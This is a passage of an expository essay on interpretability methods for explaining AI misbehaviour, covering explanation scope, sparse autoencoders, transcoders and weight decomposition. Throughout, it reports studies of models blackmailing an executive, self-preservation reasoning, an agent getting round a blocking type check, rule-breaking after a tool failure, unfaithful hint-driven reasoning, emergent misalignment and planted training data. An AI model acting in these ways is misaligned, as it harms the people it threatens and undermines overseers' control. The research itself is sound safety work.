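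Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, redraw Craver's diagram in a way that makes these choices easier to see. They replace the system at the top with a process that begins with an input, ψ_in, and ends with an output, ψ_out. In their example, a researcher taps a roundworm on the head (ψ_in) and the worm backs away (ψ_out). The worm's neurons and muscles count as components if they lie on the causal path from the tap to the movement. Moving either endpoint therefore changes what counts as a component.

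### One token, one answer or a long run

A language model computes one token at a time, so the shortest process worth explaining is the computation of a single token. This computation is practical to study because the same text always gives the same probabilities, and because many interpretability tools work at this scale, including attribution graphs, which trace the internal states that lead to one token. Explaining a single token suits behaviour that depends on one word, such as the opening of a refusal.

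The boundary between two tokens is also an unusually convenient place to start the explanation. In a standard transformer, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the text so far, because the model can recompute all its earlier activations from that text. Biologists rarely have such a starting point. Machamer and colleagues observe that a mechanism's starting conditions may result from earlier processes, but scientists idealise those conditions as a static slice of time.

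A clearly defined starting point can still come too late to explain why the model chose a harmful action. Suppose the model has already written in its reasoning that it will threaten to expose Johnson's affair. An explanation that starts after this sentence can show how the network turned that plan into an email, but not why it planned blackmail.

An investigator can check for this mistake by letting the model continue many times from different points in the text. Let $x_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of the prompt and answer together, and let $B$ be the target behaviour:

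$$r_t = P(B \mid x_{1:t})$$

If $r_t$ is already close to one at the chosen start, most of what made the behaviour likely has already happened, and the explanation should start earlier. If $r_t$ barely changes for a long stretch after the start, a later start would probably save work without losing much.

Sometimes the rate rises so gradually that no single token stands out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt and pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning,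 then the first two, and so on. From each point, they let the model finish 100 times.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were pasted in, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before a change of mind, 30% less often when it had a hint. An investigator who studied only the token that stated the answer would miss most of this process.

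For an agent, the important event may come many actions before the harmful output. Kimi K2 Thinking got around the type check only after the check had blocked its commit, so an explanation of the workaround should include the failed attempt. But an investigator can test an explanation of a long run only by replaying the run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, lists the full message history and snapshots of the files as the minimum that a company must save for this. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites or other outside services, which may respond differently the second time. The essay suggests using language models to simulate their responses. How early a testable explanation can start may therefore depend on which records were saved.

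Machamer and colleagues point out that scientists choose a mechanism's end point because it is the product they want to understand, or because it completes what they regard as a single process. For blackmail, the natural end point is when the model sends the threat. An explanation that stops when the model forms a plan leaves out anything that might have changed the plan while the model was writing the email.

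### Components and background conditions

Some parts of a system clearly do not belong to the mechanism. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of a car's mud flaps, which do nothing to make it accelerate. Other cases are harder because some things are necessary for a behaviour without seeming to explain it. A computer needs electricity to produce any output, but nobody would cite the power supply to explain why a model wrote a threat. Philosophers call such things background conditions. Machamer and colleagues give temperature, acidity and available energy as examples from cell biology, and note that textbooks often leave them out.

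One way to separate components from background conditions is to test the relationship in both directions. If a part is a component, changing it should change the behaviour, and triggering the behaviour should change what the part does. A steady power supply passes only the first half of this test, because cutting it stops the output but its voltage stays the same whether the model writes a threat or a recipe.

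Craver and colleagues show that this test can also exclude genuine components. Their example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling does not change the bracket, and adjusting the bracket does not drive the bicycle forward. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because it is involved in the steps between pushing the pedals and moving forward. Every mechanism they know of relies on stable structures like this.

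Every activation in a network depends on its weights, but the weights don't change from one prompt to the next, so comparing two prompts will never show any difference in them.

Every output needs some parts of the network, such as the final step that turns the residual stream into logits. Ablating this step stops the model from blackmailing people, but it also stops the model from writing anything else. The step is therefore a component of the mechanism by which the model writes text. But it works the same way in the blackmail run and the contrast case, so it is a background condition when the question is why the model wrote a threat in one and a polite email in the other, and it cannot explain that difference.

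A large effect on the target behaviour in an ablation experiment means little until the investigator has also measured the effect on ordinary tasks. But a part that is needed everywhere may still do something different in the blackmail run and the contrast run. Suppose an attention head copies names from earlier in the text. If it copies Johnson's name in both runs, it is background, but if it copies information about the affair only in the blackmail run, that activity belongs in the explanation. Investigators can distinguish these possibilities with activation patching, because replacing the head's activity in the blackmail run with its activity from the contrast run should affect the blackmail only if the head was copying information about the affair.

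What counts as background also depends on the contrast case. The weights are the same on both sides when comparing two prompts given to one model, but they are the only difference when comparing a model's response to the same prompt before and after a stage of training.

### Tools and surrounding software

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that an explanation be model-level excludes everything outside the network from the mechanism. This is attractive because an investigator can inspect and change anything inside the network. It becomes awkward when an agent's behaviour depends on what a tool returns. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was given a rule about which tool to use, and broke it after that tool had stopped working properly. If the process to be explained runs from the instruction to the violation, the tool's failure is part of that process but outside the network.

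The investigator could include the tool in the mechanism, or treat each of the tool's replies as the start of a new process. Splitting the run this way lets the investigator explain how the network responded to the failure using only the network's internals, but why the failure happened then needs a separate explanation.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about human thinking. Some hold that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it in the right way. Critics worry about "cognitive bloat", which Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe as the danger that the system will grow to include every causally relevant factor once the skull no longer marks the boundary. *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* argues that the two-way test is not enough to settle the dispute, because the mechanisms of cognitive behaviour can extend into the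 surroundings in ways that should not count as extended cognition.

An investigator studying a harmful output can avoid much of this dispute. They can include the email program in the mechanism that sends a threat without implying that the program is part of the model or that it thinks.

The explanation's scope is too narrow if the internal account fits runs with and without the harmful behaviour equally well, and the difference came from outside, for example from a tool error or the random choice of a token. The scope is too wide if it includes parts that could be swapped without affecting that difference. For example, an email program's inner workings do not belong in the explanation if another program that accepted the same commands would have led to the same result.

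### Written reasoning as part of the mechanism

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The network computes each sentence from the text before it, so the reasoning lies between the prompt and the action. This makes the reasoning an obvious candidate for part of the explanation, but the action may not have depended on every reason in it.

Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario with four reasoning models. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail from each model. For each sentence, they cut the text just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They compared runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning with runs that kept the original. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement.

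A model may make the same point again a few sentences later, which can hide the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the content came back, and counted how many interventions it took to remove the content for good. They call this number the sentence's resilience. Using only runs from which the content of sentence $S$ had disappeared completely, they measured the sentence's importance as

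$$I(S) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid S\text{ absent}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S\text{ present})\big)$$

where $A$ is the type of outcome and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had a negligible effect on blackmail, with an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. They were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four interventions. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would come out, had more effect. A simpler measure, which did not check whether removed content came back, made all types of sentence look about equally important.

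Macar and colleagues think the self-preservation sentences mostly rationalise the decision and do little to cause it. They call this a null finding but do not treat it as definitive, because their method examines only the text. A tendency towards self-preservation could affect the network's activations without appearing in the reasoning.

The prompt is another reason for caution, because it included the same instruction to reflect on threats to the model's goals that accounted for much of the blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning left that instruction and the emails about the shutdown in place, so the same pressure could still have influenced the plan. The experiment is good evidence that the deleted sentences had little effect, but much weaker evidence that the threat of replacement had little effect.

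An investigator should therefore test each part of the written reasoning separately. In this scenario, the planning sentences can reasonably be counted as components, but the self-preservation sentences cannot, even though they sound more like a motive. Replacing a sentence also changes the network's activations at that point in the text, so the experiment tests the words and activations together. A full explanation would show how the network came to write the plan and how later computations used it.

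The result also depends on how an investigator edits the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical objections. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the final blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects were closer, with 67.4% of the model's own sentences changing the plan in the text that followed, compared with 64.7% of the handwritten ones. So if a handwritten objection has little effect, the reason may only be that it fits badly with the surrounding text.

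A model's written reasoning can be part of the mechanism even when it doesn't describe the mechanism accurately. In the hint experiment, the reasoning never mentioned the hint, but pasting that reasoning into a prompt without the hint still passed on the hint's influence. Macar and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates who had the same CV but different names. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning about such decisions, but differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between candidates with stereotypically Black female names and those with White male names. This figure comes from a statistical model, not from an intervention, and the result was significant for only five of the eight CVs. If the figure is roughly right, an explanation that left out the reasoning would miss most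 of how the name affected the decision. Searching the reasoning for an admission of bias would rarely reveal this effect.

### How far down to go

Every component has parts of its own, so an investigator could keep dividing them until the explanation reached individual transistors. Machamer and colleagues call it "bottoming out" when researchers stop because they accept the remaining parts as fundamental or unproblematic for their purposes. Different fields stop in different places. Molecular biologists explain much by how molecules bond, and rarely turn to quantum physics to explain the bonds. The stopping point can also move as researchers discover new kinds of parts and activities.

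Interpretability researchers have not settled which activities they can accept without further explanation, whereas molecular biologists broadly agree on theirs, such as fitting together, bonding and diffusing. One interpretability researcher may stop at a direction associated with desperation, another at the attention heads that write this direction into the residual stream, and a third at the weights of those heads.

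The purpose of an explanation is the best guide to where it should start and stop. A company that wants a warning before its model cheats may only need to know that a certain direction becomes active beforehand. If the company wants to change the model so that ordinary setbacks no longer activate that direction, it also needs to know how the network computes the activation.

An explanation stops too early if its lowest part only renames the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a powder that supposedly causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". "The model blackmailed Johnson because its blackmail direction was active" has the same fault, unless the investigator can show what activates the direction or what it does in other situations. Words such as "activate" and "inhibit" can also be a warning sign, because scientists often use them as placeholders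 for processes nobody has identified yet. The encyclopedia calls a description with such gaps a mechanism sketch. A mechanism schema also leaves out detail, but researchers can fill it in when they need to.

An explanation can also go too deep. Extra detail that is the same in the contrast case does not help explain the difference, however accurate it is. The encyclopedia rejects the idea that a more detailed model is always a better explanation, and criticizes science for often pursuing ever more microscopic data with little relevance to the question.

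A failed prediction is a good reason to explain the mechanism in more detail. Suppose that steering along the desperation direction makes a model cheat on programming tasks but not on legal ones, and the explanation gives no reason to expect this. The investigator might then look at how later parts of the network respond to the direction in each case, and closely examine the place where the responses diverge. The rest of the explanation doesn't need the same detail, and the parts of the network that keep the sentences grammatical can remain black boxes.

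### How the mechanism arose

Training is part of an output's causal history, not its mechanism, but people who ask why a model gave a dangerous answer often want to know where it learned to do so.

Research on emergent misalignment has addressed both how the misbehaviour arises in training and how it works inside the model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the result depended on the apparent purpose of supplying the code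 and not on the code alone.

This experiment identifies a cause in training but does not show what changed inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for that change using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into many internal variables, called features. The researchers compared these features before and after the harmful training. A feature they associated with a "toxic persona" had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples could also restore good behaviour.

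Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar result in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. They took a direction from one misaligned version of the model and removed it from the activations of other versions trained on different harmful datasets, which greatly reduced their misbehaviour too. Models trained on different data can therefore share an important part of their mechanism, so knowing a model's training data is not enough to explain how its misbehaviour works.

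Soligo and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, that a model can learn to give only the narrow kind of bad advice if the training penalises changes elsewhere. But broad misalignment fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable, which helps to explain why ordinary training tends to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method matters too, so a shared direction is not a complete explanation.

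In these experiments, the researchers chose the harmful data themselves. An investigator with a misbehaving model usually has to search for the responsible examples among hundreds of thousands. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested a method for this search by hiding a small set of harmful examples in otherwise harmless training data. Their method compares the harmful answer with each training example, using both the model's activations and the changes to those activations that would make each response more likely. For Llama 2 7B, 98.8% of the 250 examples it ranked highest were planted ones. For an older method, based on estimating how each example had changed the weights, the figure was 10%. Planting the examples let the researchers score the methods, but real causes may be harder to tell apart from the rest of the data.

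Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behaviour that arose without anyone planting it in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and several intermediate versions. An earlier version refused harmful requests even when they included a format instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The next version often complied with these requests, but still refused when the format instruction was absent. Between the two versions, the developers had trained the model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

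To find the pairs responsible, the Goodfire researchers Xiao and Aranguri ran both versions' answers to the same harmful prompts through the earlier version and recorded its average activations, $\bar h$. They did the same with the accepted and rejected answers in each preference pair $k$:

$$b = \bar h_{\text{later answer}} - \bar h_{\text{earlier answer}}, \qquad d_k = \bar h_{\text{accepted},k} - \bar h_{\text{rejected},k}$$

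They averaged $b$ over 150 prompts, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_k$, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

They then changed the data and retrained the earlier version. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,000, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced it by 78%, though the model did slightly worse on a maths test. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four most problematic ones reduced the behaviour by 84%. The retraining is much better evidence than the similarity scores alone, because it shows that the behaviour depended on the data.

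These results explain where much of the behaviour came from and give the developers a way to reduce it, but they do not explain how a request for "no more than 50 words" turns a refusal into a harmful answer. When Xiao and Aranguri steered the earlier version with $b$, it complied with harmful requests only if a format instruction was present. The direction is therefore not enough by itself to cause compliance, and a mechanistic explanation would also have to show what the format instruction changes inside the network.

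## Choosing what to treat as parts: neurons, heads, directions and weights

To find out what a format instruction changes inside a network, an investigator must first decide which parts to compare. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates because engineers build the network out of them. Training does not necessarily divide the work by these units, so researchers have also tried directions in the activations, features that a second network learns to identify, and pieces of the weights.

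### Neurons, heads and layers

The architecture defines these parts, so an investigator can ablate or patch any of them without searching for them first.

A single coordinate of a network's activations is a sensible choice of part only if something distinguishes it from other directions in the same space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random linear transformation to a network's word vectors and reverse it in the weights that follow, which would change the meaning of every coordinate without changing the network's behavior. The residual stream is similar, so there is no particular reason to treat its individual coordinates as parts. MLP neurons are different because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, which can make training more likely to align concepts with single neurons.

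Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues think that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in large language models. Even a neuron with a clear meaning may matter little to the model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gurnee and colleagues that found single neurons responding to French text in the Pythia family of language models. Ablating one of them raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, though for one compound, adding up the activations of three neurons identified it almost perfectly.

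Attention heads show how a model moves information between positions, as when a pair of heads continues "The cat" with "sat". But a head can do several jobs, or share a job with other heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in a small language model that researchers would normally label a "previous-token head". It directs only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the same layer also attend to that token.

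Layers are coarser still, and information in the residual stream may have come from any earlier layer. Finding information about Johnson's affair at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 computed it.

### Directions

A direction can stand for a concept that the network spreads over many neurons. Researchers who look for directions usually assume that a layer's activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum, with one direction $w_i$ for each concept and a number $f_i$ for how strongly that concept is present:

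$$h \approx \sum_i f_i w_i$$

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

Researchers usually choose a concept first and then look for its direction, for example by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, or by training a probe to tell the two apart. This works well for a concept the investigator already suspects, but it won't reveal one that nobody thought of. It also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because, as Shi and colleagues note, many properties of the input can be read this way even from untrained networks with random weights.

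### Superposition

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But a layer with $n$ dimensions may represent many more than $n$ concepts as directions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls superposition. Some of those directions then can't be at right angles to each other, so reading one concept also picks up traces of others.

Shi and colleagues give a small example, with three concepts in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another:

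$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read concept $i$, the network computes $r_i = w_i \cdot h$. Any two different directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The table below shows the readings when each active concept has a strength of 1. The last column shows them after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

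| Active concepts | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only concept 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two false readings and the result is exact. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active, each halves the other's reading, so nobody could tell from the first reading alone whether concept 1 is present at half strength or at full strength alongside concept 2. When all three are active, they cancel out and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart.

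Packing concepts like this works well if they rarely occur together. If each of the three is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 0.03%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active often, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the others. When each concept was active on 20% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more concepts.

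Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. If the two coordinates in the example were neurons, the first would rise with concept 1 and fall with concepts 2 and 3. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron also responds to both concepts. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in toy networks, and wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their results applied to real ones.

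Overlap also makes steering harder to interpret. In the example, adding $w_1$ to the activation raises the first reading by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the increase in concept 1 or a decrease in a concept nobody was measuring. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that changing one concept stored this way inevitably disturbs others.

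Some overlap between directions is useful, though. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that when concepts tend to occur together, a network can arrange their overlapping directions so that one active concept strengthens the reading of another that is probably also present.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once, without a list of concepts to search for. It is a separate, simple network that researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the model. It turns each activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

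$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $D$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$, while $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU. Each entry $z_i$ is a feature, in the sense of an internal state, and column $i$ of $D$ is its direction. In the original design, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance. In the example with three concepts, an autoencoder with three features could use $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ as its directions. It could then exactly rebuild any activation that contains only one concept, using one active feature. A method limited to two directions could not give each of the three concepts its own direction.

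After training an autoencoder, researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can thus find a part they had not thought to look for, as OpenAI's researchers did with the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment. Autoencoders can be very large. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were in use.

One weakness of autoencoders is that their training rewards features for rebuilding activations, whether or not the model's output depends on what those features capture. Shi and colleagues describe how Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with one trained mainly to preserve the model's output. The ordinary one had 593 features clustered around a single direction along which the activations varied a lot, while the other had two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed what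 the model wrote.

Good scores can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for requests about weapons. A larger one might have separate features for guns, explosives and poisons, and an even larger one might have a feature for a single question about explosives.

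The penalty on active features encourages an autoencoder to combine concepts into one feature. It could rebuild the activation for a French recipe from one feature for French and one for recipes, but a single feature for French recipes incurs a smaller penalty. A related fault is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive where a narrower one already covers the same information. A feature for words beginning with "s" might fail to respond to "snake" because the feature for snakes already covers the first letter. Shi and colleagues report that a design called the Matryoshka autoencoder reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The design requires the first part of the feature list to rebuild the activation without the rest.

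A larger autoencoder can split one feature into several. This casts doubt on the idea that features are natural parts of the network, because the number of features depends on the size the researcher chooses for the autoencoder. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one feature for every text in its training data, and its features would then catalogue those texts instead of identifying parts of the network.

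Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only for people who expect a single correct decomposition, and that broad and narrow features may suit different purposes. But splitting can still mislead an investigator. If a network's response to weapons requests involves forty narrow features, ablating any one of them may have almost no effect, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the topic of weapons doesn't affect the response. Ablating related features together can guard against this.

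### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one place, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same form, but researchers train it to reproduce what an MLP does to its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b) + c$$

This makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ adds to the stream, and $u_j$ the direction that a later feature $j$ reads. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

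$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot u_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets comes from the transcoder's weights, so an investigator can calculate it once and use it for every prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Explanations that use features can be much shorter than those that use neurons. Shi and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues on how a Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 autoencoder features explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But the model broke down when the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that the features did not reconstruct, so the shorter explanation depended on something nobody had interpreted.

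Transcoders have the same problem. In addition, the connections that an investigator traces belong to the substitute, and they match the model's own connections only as far as the substitute is accurate. In attribution graphs, researchers put everything the transcoders miss into "error nodes", so the result matches the model's output exactly on the chosen prompt, however poor the transcoders are. Researchers also usually hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show how the network used information from an earlier instruction but not why it attended to that instruction. If an agent's harmful act depends on linking a threat in one email with an affair in another, the graph could leave out the most important step.

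### Pieces of the weights

The weights turn one state into the next, so another option is to divide the weights themselves into parts. Calculating how strongly a weight matrix connects two known directions is an unreliable way to do this because of superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain, citing work by Olah and colleagues. The result also includes contributions from every other concept whose direction overlaps with either of the two, and in a toy model these contributions produced false connections as large as some real ones.

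Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for a division of the weights in which most pieces are unnecessary most of the time. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

A rank-one piece maps an activation $h$ to $u_c (v_c \cdot h)$. It measures how far $h$ points along $v_c$ and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations on concepts in superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out.

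The pieces have to meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights. Including $\Delta$ guarantees this, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- On that input, it should be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. Being rank-one is not always enough, because the sum of two unrelated pieces can also be rank-one. An extra penalty on pieces that the network needs often therefore encourages training to separate them.

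To work out which pieces are needed, a second network estimates the importance of every piece at every token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta$$

A piece with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models.

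There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and uses an adversarial search to find others that are especially damaging. The search adjusts the values of $m_c$ step by step to make the altered model's output as bad as possible. Training then has to find pieces and importance estimates for which even these values do little damage to the output.

The method tests removing different combinations of pieces because their effects can cancel out. Suppose piece A raises the logit of a token by 2 and piece B lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would treat both as unimportant. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 2, which shows that the output depends on A. Testing combinations also rules out a decomposition with one memorised piece for each training text, because such pieces would spoil the output on other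 texts whenever the method left them switched on.

### The test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

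The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the pieces but without $\Delta$, the loss was 2.72, and with random partial removals it was 2.84. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as important gave a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.94 after about 12%, so the important pieces reproduce a much weaker model than the one under study.

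The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by using each to replace all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting those parts. But they had trained VPD to match the final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained and tested both methods on a range of shared objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, although its performance depended less on the training objective.

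To test how easy the parts were to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts did about as well as the ordinary transcoders' features once they ignored importance values below 0.1.

The clearest difference between VPD and the transcoders was in splitting. The researchers trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, counted slightly differently from the earlier figure of 10,000. When they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion. VPD's stable count removes one reason to think that the researcher's settings produced the pieces, though it doesn't prove that they are the network's real parts.

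VPD can also find attention computations that several heads share. In the second layer, which contains the "previous-token head", the researchers found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights that interact strongly over short distances in most of the heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating the other query pieces made no noticeable difference. The same query piece also works with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Treating that one head as the part that attends to the previous token would therefore miss the other heads involved and what else that head does.

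### How far the method goes

VPD's protection against misleading combinations is limited. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial search for longer, the divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So removing supposedly unimportant pieces in certain ways can completely change the output. They argue that requiring perfect protection would be too strict, because an adversarial search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. They say they don't know how much protection is enough.

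Whether a set of parts seems sufficient depends on how researchers ablate the rest. In one test, the model had to supply the closing bracket in a short formula. A set of 14 pieces was enough when the researchers cut back all the others as far as each one's importance allowed, but the prediction failed completely when an adversarial search chose how much of each to remove. A short list of parts that reproduces the output may therefore leave out much of the computation.

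In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers said that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate with the paper's method if the network used all of them at every token.

The biggest limit is the size of the model. A four-layer network that closes brackets is too simple to plan blackmail, and a model that can plan it may be harder to separate into parts. When the researchers announced VPD, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about, but later tests by other groups give reason for doubt. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B and one in Qwen3-8B. On a similar odd-one-out test, VPD's pieces scored 0.20 and 0.22, while guessing would score 0.20. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition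 for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found that the original version of VPD did not reproduce the model's behaviour accurately enough to include in their comparison of circuits. These results are not conclusive, because both groups were promoting rival methods and tested VPD on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model.

Cao and colleagues link each piece of a weight matrix to one feature of the activations, and use the piece only when that feature is active. They also train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers. Their pieces scored 0.62 on the Gemma matrix and 0.57 on the Qwen one. They show that a transcoder can be seen as a special case of this approach, so dividing activations and dividing weights are less distinct than they first appear. Their pieces are easier to label,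 but they left out VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. That requirement is meant to expose pieces that cancel out, so their pieces have not been tested for this problem.

Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between them connects to only a few inputs and outputs. Their method needs less than 1% as much data as the methods they compared it with, and they have tried it on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. They warn that the units are not always independent and that a unit may have more than one meaning.

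For a first search in a model capable of blackmail, directions and features are still more practical than pieces of the weights. Pieces of the weights are most useful for explaining what directions and features explain poorly, such as how attention heads work together.

### What a part represents

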